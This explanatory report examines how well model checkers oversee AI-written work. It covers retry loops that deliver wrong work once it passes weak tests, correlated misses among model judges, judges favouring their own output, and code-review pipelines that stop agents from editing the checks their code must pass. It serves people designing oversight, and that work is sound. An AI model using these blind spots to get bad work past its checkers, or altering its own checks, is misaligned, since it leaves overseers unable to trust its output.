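If work is delivered before it is checked, nobody has to wait for the check. This is reasonable when people can still easily undo the work after the check finishes. RADAR does this for some code changes that Meta's engineers write themselves. If a change passes the automatic checks and falls in the lowest-risk 5%, its author can merge it at once, and a colleague reviews it later. If it also passes a stricter set of checks, RADAR drops the later review. Changes by bots merge after a set delay, during which a person can reject them. RADAR does not handle code that falls under financial-reporting law or needs additional reviews.

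*SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, treats escalation as too slow if the expected wait for a person is longer than the period in which people can undo the action without growing costs. Suppose a bank can recall a transfer for 30 minutes. If reviews finish two hours after escalation on average, as in the queue with 9.5 arrivals an hour, about 78% would finish too late. Halving the arrivals would reduce the average to 11 minutes, but about 7% would still finish too late. *SARC* requires the system to refuse an action when nobody can review it in time. A team that finds this too restrictive can add reviewers or escalate fewer kinds of action.

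Undoing a change doesn't always undo its effects. If a fix to the export button is faulty, the team can restore the old version, and users lose only a little time. The team can restore old payment code just as quickly, but the faulty code may already have charged customers twice. The check therefore has to come before changes to payment code go live, and before actions such as emailing customers, publishing confidential data or deleting files that have no backup.

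Even then, the check can often run while other work continues. *SAVE-WAM* (2026) describes a robot that checks its next movement while it carries out the current one. The check usually finishes before the robot needs the result, so it adds almost no waiting. However, the check relies on a slightly older view of the surroundings.

Software agents have a similar problem if something changes between the check and the action. *AOSpec* (2026) presents a system that predicts an agent's next slow action and runs it early in an isolated copy of the environment. The system uses the result only if the agent then chooses that same action and the original environment hasn't changed since it was copied. A harness could apply the same test before an irreversible step. If a checker approves deleting a folder and someone then saves a new file there, the harness should ask for a new check.

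## How much does a checker's approval tell you?

The chance that approved work is correct depends on the author model as well as on the checker. Let p be the share of tasks that the author model gets right, t the share of good work that the checker passes, and f the share of bad work that it passes. Good work that passes makes up a share pt of all tasks, and bad work that passes makes up (1 − p)f. The share of approved work that is correct is therefore

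pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

A checker's approval gives less assurance on harder tasks, because the author model gets more of them wrong. Suppose a checker passes 95% of good work and 20% of bad work. If the author model gets 700 of 1,000 tasks right, the checker passes 665 good results and 60 bad ones, so about 92% of the approved work is correct. If the tasks are harder and the model gets only 200 right, the same checker passes 190 good results and 160 bad ones, so only 54% of the approved work is correct. Approval multiplies the odds that work is correct by the ratio of the two pass rates (t/f), which is 4.75 here. That turns odds of 7 to 3 into about 11 to 1, but odds of 1 to 4 into only about 1.2 to 1.

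To make approval more reliable on hard tasks, a team needs a checker that passes less of the bad work (a lower f). Passing all of the good work instead of 95% would raise the share of approved work that is good only from 54% to 56%. Passing 2% of the bad work instead of 20% would raise it to 92%.

Some checkers are much weaker than the one in this example. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed how eight judge models rated answers to competition mathematics problems by Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model from Meta. On average, the judges passed 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones. At those rates, approval raises a 70% chance that an answer is correct to 81%, and a 20% chance to 31%. A majority vote over nine judge calls did no better, because many wrong answers got approval from most of the judges.

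The rates t and f also change with the work. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that checkers recognize correct answers less reliably on harder problems, and that stronger author models make errors that are harder to detect. Iyengar found the second effect in code. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, 1.5% of wrong programs by the weak model Vicuna-7B passed the standard tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o. So a team that switches to a better author model can't assume that its checker still catches the same share of errors. Approved work from the stronger model can still be more reliable, because that model makes fewer mistakes. If all good work passes, a model that is right 90% of the time with an f of 0.31 has approved work that is 97% correct, compared with 88% for a model that is right 10% of the time with an f of 0.015.

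### Why retrying until something passes can backfire

Suppose a harness makes the author model start over whenever the checker rejects its work, and delivers the first attempt that passes. In practice, easy tasks pass early, so most retries go to hard tasks, where an approved result is less likely to be correct. If all tasks were equally hard, retries would deliver more results without changing the share that is correct.

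In this example, the author model works on 2,000 tasks. It gets 90% of attempts right on half of them and 10% right on the other half. The checker again passes 95% of good work and 20% of bad work. The table shows what happens to the tasks at each attempt, rounded to whole tasks.

| Attempt | Tasks still open | Correct results approved | Wrong results approved | Share of these approvals that are correct |
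|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 950 | 200 | 83% |
| 2 | 850 | 176 | 133 | 57% |
| 3 | 541 | 63 | 95 | 40% |
| 4 | 383 | 38 | 69 | 36% |
| All later attempts | 277 | 96 | 181 | 35% |

With a single attempt, 83% of the approved work is correct. With unlimited retries, every task eventually gets an approved result, but only 66% of those results are correct. The retries add about 373 correct results and 477 wrong ones.

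Whether that is a loss depends on how much damage a wrong result does. If a wrong result costs as much as a correct one is worth, a second attempt is worth making but a third is not. If a wrong result costs five times as much, even the first attempt loses money. A team could allow two attempts and then pass the task to a person. In this example, 97% of the tasks that fail twice are hard ones, so people would spend their time where the checker's approval is least reliable.

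*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024; first circulated as "Inference Scaling fLaws") made this argument and tested it on code. The study used HumanEval's standard tests as the checker and a much larger set of hidden tests to determine which programs were correct. In one task, a program had to return the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also cut off the decimals, but it passed the standard tests because they contained only whole numbers.

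Stroebl and colleagues drew 200 programs per task from each model and simulated retries with different limits on the number of attempts. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed lost between 0 and 8 points, and a task with no passing program scored 0. The score did not count computing time. When the penalty for a wrong program was 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. When the penalty was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero. With more attempts, the share of passing programs that were wrong rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

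The example's split into easy and hard tasks is close to the one measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. There, 58% of the tasks were easy, with 87% of attempts correct, and 42% were hard, with 13% correct. The standard tests passed all correct programs and a quarter of the wrong ones. With these figures, the formula predicts that 84% of approved programs are correct if the model gets one attempt per task, and 72% if it gets unlimited retries.

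Retries also can't always make up for a weak author model. If a strong model's first attempts are correct more often than a weak model's approved work, no number of retries will make the weak model as accurate. Stroebl and colleagues found several models that could not match GPT-4o by retrying.

Human experts have confirmed the pattern in mathematics. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), they rechecked answers that an automatic verifier had passed. When a model had needed two attempts to get an answer accepted, 28% of the accepted answers were wrong. This rose to 35% for three or four attempts and 49% for five to eight. Two model judges also rechecked answers, but found only 24% and 13% wrong in the five-to-eight group, so a team relying on either judge would have underestimated the error rate there by at least half.

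### Stricter checkers and repairs

Later work shows that the limit Stroebl and colleagues describe depends on the kind of checker. A test either passes or fails, but many model checkers give a score, and a team can raise the score required for approval. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *ROC-n-reroll* that this makes approved work more accurate as long as each increase removes a larger proportion of the bad work than of the good. A stricter setting also requires more attempts. Suppose that in the example it passes 50% of good work and only 2% of bad work. With unlimited retries, 87% of results are then correct instead of 66%, but a hard task takes about 15 attempts on average instead of fewer than 4.

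Dorner and colleagues also proved that a checker's results with few attempts per task do not predict its results with many. Two checkers can perform equally well with few attempts but diverge as the number grows, because the results depend at first on how they score ordinary answers and later on whether their highest scores go to correct ones. A trial with two or three attempts per task is therefore a poor guide to how a checker will perform in a harness that makes fifty.

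When an agent has only one attempt, a strict checker can do more harm than good. Iyengar examined an open coding agent that solved 32.5% of its SWE-bench Verified issues on the first attempt. When a model checker had to approve the patch before submission, the share fell to 25.1%, because the checker rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt. Iyengar's planning method sets the checker's strictness from a small sample of tasks with known answers. It used no checker for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more. This comparison counts a rejected patch as a failure, but for payment code, rejecting a good patch may be much less harmful than merging a bad one, so a strict checker could be worthwhile even for a single attempt.

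All these calculations assume that each attempt starts from nothing. In a repair, the author model is given the checker's objections, so its chance of success can rise from one round to the next. Stroebl and colleagues did not test this case. But a harness that repeats repairs until the checker approves still stops at the first version whose faults the checker can't detect.

### What mathematicians found in approved proofs

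In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model, on the 700 Erdős problems that a public database then listed as open. Aletheia includes a checker that reads proofs written in ordinary language, and the checker passed 212 answers. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that mathematicians then graded those answers, marking 12 as ambiguous and reaching a verdict on the other 200.

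| Experts' verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not for the problem Erdős intended | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct and meaningful | 13 | 6.5% |

Most approvals were wrong because the problems were so hard that Aletheia rarely solved one, so these figures do not show that the checker was unusually bad. The team graded only the answers that passed, so t and f are unknown, but the totals narrow them down. If the checker passed 95% of the technically correct answers, Aletheia produced about 66 of them, and the checker passed about 22% of the flawed ones. If it passed only half of the technically correct answers, it passed about 24% of the flawed ones. In both cases, the checker stopped more than three quarters of the flawed answers.

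The checker was still useful because it reduced the number of answers people had to read from 700 to 212. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, quickly narrowed these to 27, which specialists then examined closely. Human judgment wasn't exact either. When five mathematicians graded one proof, four accepted it and the fifth found one step too loosely argued, and they still disagreed after discussing it.

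Of the 13 meaningful answers, four appeared to be new, and two of those settled only part of a problem. The other nine problems already had solutions in the literature. Finding those solutions took the team longer than checking the proofs, and the number of apparently new answers fell from nine to four during the search.

Later systems have done better, though on different problems. In *Bolzano*, Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026) ran a system of the same name on about 3,800 open problems from research papers. It flagged 485 outputs as promising, and the team counts about 214 (44%) as solved, though most of that count is an estimate based partly on models' own assessments. For 420 problems from papers at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, Bolzano flagged 41 outputs. The team checked four carefully, and the source papers' authors confirmed all four, though in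 two cases they reviewed only the main idea. The other 37 are unsettled, so four out of 41 is only a lower bound on accuracy.

Developers can also check proofs with Lean instead of relying on a model's reading. In August 2026, OpenAI released its Astra model's solutions to ten open problems, with Lean proofs for all ten, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). With Lean, f is practically zero for invalid steps, so even a very low p does not make an accepted proof doubtful. But Lean would not have helped with the 50 Erdős answers that solved the wrong problem.

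### Would maintainers merge code that passes the tests?

Automated tests are the usual checker for code. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the evaluation organization METR, compared the tests' approval with the judgment of the people who run software projects. Four active maintainers of three open-source Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for issues from SWE-bench Verified and decided whether they would merge each one. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

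METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers did not know which patches came from AI. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so a rejection does not always mean that a patch is bad. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the patches than when the tests did, compared with 35 points lower before the adjustment. The gap appeared in all three projects. The evidence that it was growing over time was weak, and the trend largely disappeared when METR included only the leading model at each date.

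The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not fix the issue, some broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. For many issues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches failed the tests, while Claude Opus 4's passed but had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality.

The study probably overstates how much of this work would be wasted in practice. The agents submitted one version and could not respond to comments, as a human contributor would, and METR expects better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study is also more than a year old. But METR told the maintainers to ignore whether a patch included tests, which favoured the agents. The maintainers also could not run the projects' usual automated checks, so they may have missed some faults.

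### Missed faults and wrong requirements

A checker can approve bad work because it misses a fault or because it checks the wrong requirement. Suppose the user who reported the broken export button needs a file with every row of a table. If the code drops the last row and the checker doesn't notice, it has missed a fault. If the checker's instructions only require that a file download when the user presses the button, it can follow them correctly and still approve a fix that leaves out rows the user needs.

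The Erdős results contain both kinds of error. The checker missed faults in 137 of the 200 answers, and another 50 were valid proofs that answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask. Even if the checker had caught every flawed proof, only 13 of the remaining 63 answers (about 21%) would have been meaningful. In METR's study, the tests passed some patches that did not fix the issue or that broke other code. The tests also did not cover code quality, so maintainers could still reject a patch that met every tested requirement.

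A wrong requirement can also make a checker reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of coding tasks, are broken. Some tests are too weak and pass incomplete fixes. Others require details that the task description never mentions, so they fail working solutions. Some descriptions leave out a requirement or contradict the tests. Engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while a process led by AI agents did so in 4.1%. The agents may be less likely than people to notice what a test fails to cover.

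A better checker, more tests or a second reviewer can catch faults that the first check missed, at least if the reviewers don't make the same errors. None of these helps much if every reviewer works from the same wrong requirement, which needs a different remedy. In that case, adding checkers may even make matters worse, because several approvals look more convincing than one.

Most of the 50 misdirected Erdős answers arose because some mathematical terms have more than one accepted meaning, and nobody had told Aletheia which meanings the database uses. A team can prevent such errors by giving both models the relevant definitions. It can also have the checker compare the result with the original request instead of a summary. In Bolzano's final audit, for example, a model reads the source paper and uses the extracted version of the problem only as a hint. A code reviewer could likewise read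 the user's complaint alongside the acceptance criteria.

Checking an answer does not help when the original request is wrong. The database entry for Erdős Problem 75 accurately copied the statement from one of Erdős's papers, and the AI system Aletheia correctly solved the problem as written. The team learned that Erdős had misstated the problem only after consulting outside experts.

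## Do checkers miss the same errors as the models they check?

If one checker misses 20% of faults, a team might expect a second, equally good checker to bring the share down to 4% (20% of 20%). That works only if their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one checker doesn't make a miss by the other more likely. In general, two checkers that each miss a share m of faults will both miss

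m² + r × m(1 − m)

Here r is the correlation between the two checkers' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the checkers always miss the same faults. If each checker misses 20% of faults (m = 0.2) and r is 0.5, 12% of faults get past both. The second checker then catches 8 of every 20 faults that the first missed, compared with 16 if their misses were independent.

Correlation between checkers' errors makes a large difference on hard tasks. In the earlier example, the author model got only 20% of hard tasks right, and 54% of the work that the checker approved was correct. Requiring approval from two such checkers raises that share to 85% if their errors are independent, but only to 66% if their correlation is 0.5.

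Even when the correlation between checkers' misses is low, there may be a group of faults that no checker can detect. Suppose 5% of faults break a requirement that appears only in an email none of the models received. Each checker still misses 20% of all faults, and the checkers' misses are independent for the other 95%.

| Number of checkers | All miss, fully independent | All miss, 5% undetectable |
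|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.0% |

In the last column, the correlation between any two checkers is only 0.21, but the share of missed faults never falls below 5%, no matter how many checkers the team adds.

### How often models make the same mistakes

When two models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer far more often than they would by picking at random. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another, HELM. On HELM, where each question has three wrong answers, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On the other leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the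 average was 42%, compared with about 13%. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

Pairs of models from the same developer agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on the other leaderboard, after the researchers accounted for accuracy and other features. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Kim and colleagues then used strong models as judges, which marked an answer right if it matched their own. Every judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted the wrong answers it shared with them.

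To study judges that read free-text answers, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, first needed a measure of how alike two models are. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure removes that part:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A similarity of 0 means two models agree no more often than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. Suppose two models each get 90% of a set of four-option questions right. If they were independent, they would agree on about 81% of the questions, almost always on the right answer. If they instead agree on 90%, their similarity is about 0.46. The full version of the measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

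Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark 39 models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges. With accuracy controlled for, the correlations for individual judges ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

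In a separate comparison of 130 models on multiple-choice questions, Goel and colleagues found that mistakes by models from different developers became more alike as accuracy rose. The models are old, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from reviewing code. Better checkers can also let fewer faults through even if their misses are more correlated. If two checkers each miss 20% of faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, 8.8% of faults get past both. If each misses 10% and the correlation is 0.5, 5.5% get past both.

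### How much a panel of judges is worth

A common way to estimate the value of a panel is to convert its k judges into a smaller number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families as judges. They decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

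A majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of 1,000 questions, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Human readers often disagree about the sentences in these questions, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings. But Kohli also found that the judges' votes were worth about two independent votes in a different task, where they chose the better of two answers.

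Disagreement on the panel can still help a team decide which questions to send to people. The nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 questions and were right on 290 of them. If a team accepted unanimous verdicts and sent everything else to people, only 29 wrong answers out of 1,000 would go unread, compared with 282 if it relied on the best judge alone. But people would have to handle the other 681 questions, so the panel would save less than a third of their work.

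The reason models fail together is less clear. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) attributes most of the pattern to some questions being hard for every model. Across 27,842 questions, median similarity on Goel and colleagues' measure was about 0.50, but the median correlation left after adjusting for each question's difficulty was close to zero. A smaller follow-up with ten model services still found a weak link between model families. Developer names barely predicted which models failed together.

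However, this adjustment estimates difficulty from the models' own results, so a misconception that most models share also counts as difficulty. Kohli found that difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall in the main test. Whether both checkers misunderstand a fault or find it too hard, it gets through, so the cause doesn't change the final error rate, but it does affect the remedy. Another developer's model may not share the misconception, while a fault that is hard for every model calls for a stronger checker or a decisive test.

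### Do models favour their own work?

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) makes this point about earlier studies, in which a strong model could look biased for preferring its own answers to a much weaker model's.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) avoids the problem by testing checkers only on wrong answers. Six models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged all the wrong answers. The analysis allowed for how lenient each checker was and for how easily each model's errors passed in general. Every checker was still more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself.

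Hiding the author's name does little to prevent this. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared judges' rankings of their own medical answers with outside judges' rankings of the same answers. All the judges ranked their own answers higher than the outside judges did, and they favoured other models from their own family by about as much. Hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges also favoured their own work when scoring against a rubric. On programming tasks, the bias was stronger when a judge identified the code as its own.

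In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge sets of story requirements. Models had picked the requirements from a shared list, so the sets had no writing style to recognise. Without labels, self-preference disappeared. With labels, the judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own and lower scores to sets labelled as another model's, even when the labels were false. Together, the studies suggest that judges respond both to labels and to something familiar in the text. A team can easily remove the labels, but not the style of a program or a report.

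How many errors a checker misses may depend more on the strength of the model that wrote the answer than on whether the checker wrote it. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of how well models find errors in difficult mathematics, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both missed more errors in Gemini's answers than in the other models', so GPT-5 had more trouble with Gemini's mistakes than with its own. All three models most easily found the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest author.

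These results suggest that a checker tested on planted errors, or on a different model's mistakes, may look better than it will be in use. The share of bad work it passes is more informative when measured on real mistakes by the model whose work it will review.

### Eight models as a review committee

Peer review lets researchers compare models with people on long documents, because conferences keep the human reviews. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences from 2021 to 2025. A single model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as another human reviewer's did. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers would. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers.

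Even pooled, the eight reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Human reviewers also miss much of what their colleagues notice. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) estimates that one person raises about 20% of the issues that all of a paper's reviewers raise, and that four people raise about 60%. In 81% of cases, only one reviewer mentions an issue. By that standard, the eight models found about as many of the human-raised weaknesses (53% to 67%) as three to five people would. The comparison is rough and favours the people, because their own comments define the full list. It fits the estimate based on scores fairly well, since in both cases eight models are equivalent to far fewer than eight people.

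Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports that after the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Nine models then acted as the conference official who makes the final decision. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human ones. In one case, all nine recommended accepting a paper that the conference had rejected, but most would have rejected it after reading the human reviews. Some of the gap between the two rates is expected, because the conference also based its decisions on the human reviews.

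Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, such as using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores. The study uses human judgments as the standard, and the models get no credit in its main count of missed weaknesses for real problems that only they noticed.

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews were better than reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they tried. But *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found excessive agreement among AI reviewers, both on the same paper and across different papers. A second AI review may therefore add less than a second human one, even if the first AI review is better than the first human one. A journal might gain more by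 replacing one of its three human reviewers with a model than by replacing all three.

### Does a model from another developer help?

Using another developer's model reduces the overlap, but not by much. Song compared which planted errors different reviews found. When Claude reviewed the same work in two fresh sessions, both sessions found about 52% of the errors that either one found. For reviews by different models, the overlap was 37% to 46%. Claude did best on code, while other developers' models did best on documents.

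A second checker whose misses overlap less with the first's can be worth having even if it is somewhat weaker. Suppose the first checker misses 20% of faults. If the second also misses 20%, and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, both miss 12% of faults. If the second misses 30% but the correlation is 0.2, both miss about 10%. The weaker checker may also raise more false alarms. A team has to measure the correlation on its own work, because a different brand name doesn't guarantee a low correlation.

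In *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer objects that Anthropic's code review, in which several agents vote on each finding, uses only Claude. The developer's log covers five weeks in which Codex, Grok or Gemini also reviewed changes. In 51 cases, the second model reviewed a change that Claude had already reviewed, and it found at least one real bug in 45 of them and a serious one in 29. The serious bugs included a refund that the code counted twice after a payment timeout and a flaw that let one user read another's files. About a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong.

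This is weak evidence, as paddo largely acknowledges. Claude ran at only medium effort. Some code changed between the two reviews, so a few of the bugs did not exist when Claude reviewed the code. One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews with a serious bug, and all 44 serious bugs come from about ten changes. A small model extracted the counts from the reports, and the developer only spot-checked them. Claude also decided which findings were real, so the log may omit bugs that Claude failed to recognize even after another model pointed them out.

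The log also has no comparison with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs. The developer's separate tests on past changes suggest that a model often makes the same mistakes when it is run again. Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction to users at four different effort settings. On another change, no model from any developer passed.

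### What a fresh session and running the code can change

A fresh session removes the earlier conversation, including any mistaken reasoning in it, but the model keeps the same training. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured how consistent such reviews are. Three Claude models reviewed 90 patches that other agents had written for Django, a widely used web framework, at low, medium and high effort. All 90 patches had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a recheck by the researchers.

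When Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 20 of the patches a second time at high effort, it gave the same verdict on all 20, so repetition caught no additional errors. More effort did help. Opus accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort. The researchers also had all three models review three patches that a software error had excluded from the main sample. Two of these were wrong, and both passed all nine combinations of model and effort. If the nine reviews had been independent, a wrong patch would have had less than a 1% chance of passing them all. Two patches are too few to estimate how often this happens, and all nine reviewers were Claude models.

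Running code can help a checker catch errors that both models would otherwise miss, because the result of a test doesn't depend on what either model expected. Zhang and colleagues' inexpensive checker improved the work of stronger models this way. *VeriHarness* gives a similar reason why a check by the same model can help: the checker uses the same tools on one specific claim.

The checker still has to decide what to test, and it can make the same mistake there as the model that wrote the code. All the reviewers in the study by Shen and colleagues could run code and write tests, but they typically ran only one or two tests, and even in the best setting they accepted 45% of the wrong patches. Opus had also memorised many of Django's official fixes in training. It accepted 71% of wrong patches in reviews that seemed to draw on those memorised fixes, compared with 46% in the others, although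 harder patches could explain the difference. The true miss rate may be lower, because the stricter tests for 32 of the 55 wrong patches check behaviour that the original issue may not have required.

The same study gives some support for cheap checkers. At high effort, the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 51% of the wrong patches, compared with 47% for Opus at medium effort, and each review cost about 8% as much as an Opus review. Haiku also rejected 4 of the 35 correct patches, while Opus rejected 2. The sample is too small to show which is more accurate. But at 0.8 cents per review, Haiku is worth using if it catches an occasional fault, even if it misses many of the same faults as the model that wrote the patch.

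### Sharing the same faulty material

Checkers can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same document. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a system that writes scientific papers and checks each sentence against a list of claims from the experiments. When people examined five finished papers, including some by a single agent, they found one wrong number among 618. Most of the remaining errors were conclusions broader than the experiments supported. For example, one experiment tested only logistic regression, but the paper drew a conclusion about linear classifiers, the larger group that includes it. The checker accepted the sentence because it matched an entry in the list. Another developer's model might also have accepted it if it had used the same list.

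In *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, Zinner (2026) tested whether models fail together more often when they share the same input. Eight model services repaired damaged records, either all working from the same damaged version or each from a different one. The average failure rate was almost the same, at 59.9% with a shared version and 59.2% with separate ones. But all eight failed on 7.0% of the records when they shared a version, compared with 4.6% when they did not. The experiment used artificial records and did not meet its own criteria for a confirmed result, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It still shows why a team can't judge a panel of checkers by its members' average accuracy. A team can remove some shared causes of error by giving each checker the original request and source files, and by keeping the checkers' findings separate until all have finished.

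### Estimating what every checker missed

A team can use the overlap between checkers' findings to estimate how much they all missed. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) gives an example in which AI reviewers recommend papers to a conference and experts confirm which recommendations are good. Among papers that a third reviewer did not recommend, reviewer A alone found 30 good ones, reviewer B alone found 30, and both found 6. So A found 6 of B's 36 good papers, or one in six. If A also found one in six of the good papers that B missed, then B missed 180, since A found 30 of them. Neither reviewer found the other 150.

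The same calculation works for bugs if someone has confirmed which reported bugs are real. But it assumes that the reviewers miss items independently. If they tend to miss the same items, A finds fewer than one in six of those that B missed, so the true number is above 150 and the estimate is only a minimum. If two checkers reported exactly the same bugs, the estimate would be zero, even if both had missed the same hundred others.

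## What happened when software teams moved review from people to models?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each published figures on how models review code internally, and they give the models different amounts of authority. OpenAI's standard reviewer comments on changes, while Meta's system merges some changes without a person. Anthropic's started with comments only, but within a year the company let some changes through with no human approver.

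### Anthropic's first reviewer could not approve changes

In March 2026, Anthropic released a version of the review system it was already running on nearly all its own pull requests. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, output per engineer had tripled in a year, and reviewers were skimming many pull requests instead of reading them closely.

When someone opens a pull request, several agents look for bugs in parallel. The system then tries to confirm each suspected bug, drops those it can't confirm and ranks the rest by severity. The author receives one summary comment and notes on the relevant lines. Large changes get more agents and a deeper reading than trivial ones. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. *Code Review*, Anthropic's documentation for the product, states that findings neither approve nor block a pull request, so a person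 still makes that decision.

The reviewer found something in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, averaging 7.5 findings, and in 31% of those with under 50, averaging 0.5. It flagged a single-line change to a live service that looked routine but would have broken the service's login system. The engineer fixed it before merging and said they would not have caught it alone. While reviewing code in TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, the reviewer found an older bug in adjacent code. The bug wiped a store of encryption keys every time the system synchronized.

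The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% before the system to 54% with it. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The true rate of false alarms is probably higher, since engineers may ignore a wrong comment without marking it. Neither figure measures how many bugs the system missed.

### One change, from first test to release

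By October, Claude was writing about 90% of the code for Claude Code. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026) argues that whether a person read a change is a poor guide to its safety. The team prefers to ask what could go wrong with the change and which check is best suited to catch it.

Suppose Claude has written a fix for the broken export button. Before it opens a pull request, it runs the tests, builds the application and runs a *linter*, a program that flags suspicious or untidy code. A second agent reads the changed lines in a fresh session. Claude has reviewed and repaired most changes at least once before anyone asks a person to look at them.

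Once the pull request is open, automatic checks run the tests on several platforms and confirm that the application still builds. Review agents search for bugs in parallel while other agents vote on each finding, and a separate review covers security. A failed check or an open finding from either review blocks the merge, whereas findings from the product released in March were only advisory.

A classifier then estimates the risk of the change and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it. According to *When code review starts looking like test infrastructure* (claudenews, 2026), an anonymous commentary on the team's account, a documentation change needs no human approval and a high-risk change needs approval from two people. Changes to some files always need a person's approval, and paddo lists billing, the program that updates users' copies of the software, and the files that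 define the automatic checks. An agent's approval never counts as a person's. The list makes sense because billing errors are hard to undo, a broken updater may be unable to deliver its own repair, and an agent that could edit the checks could weaken the ones its own code has to pass.

After approval, the fix joins a *merge queue*, which repeats the checks with the fix applied to the newest version of the code. This is necessary because two changes that work separately can fail together. The merged code starts behind a *flag*, a switch that turns a feature on or off without a new release. Anthropic's employees use it first, then customers who have chosen the latest version, then everyone else. The author and the engineer on call watch for problems. If the new export fails, they can turn off the flag, correct the code or restore the old version.

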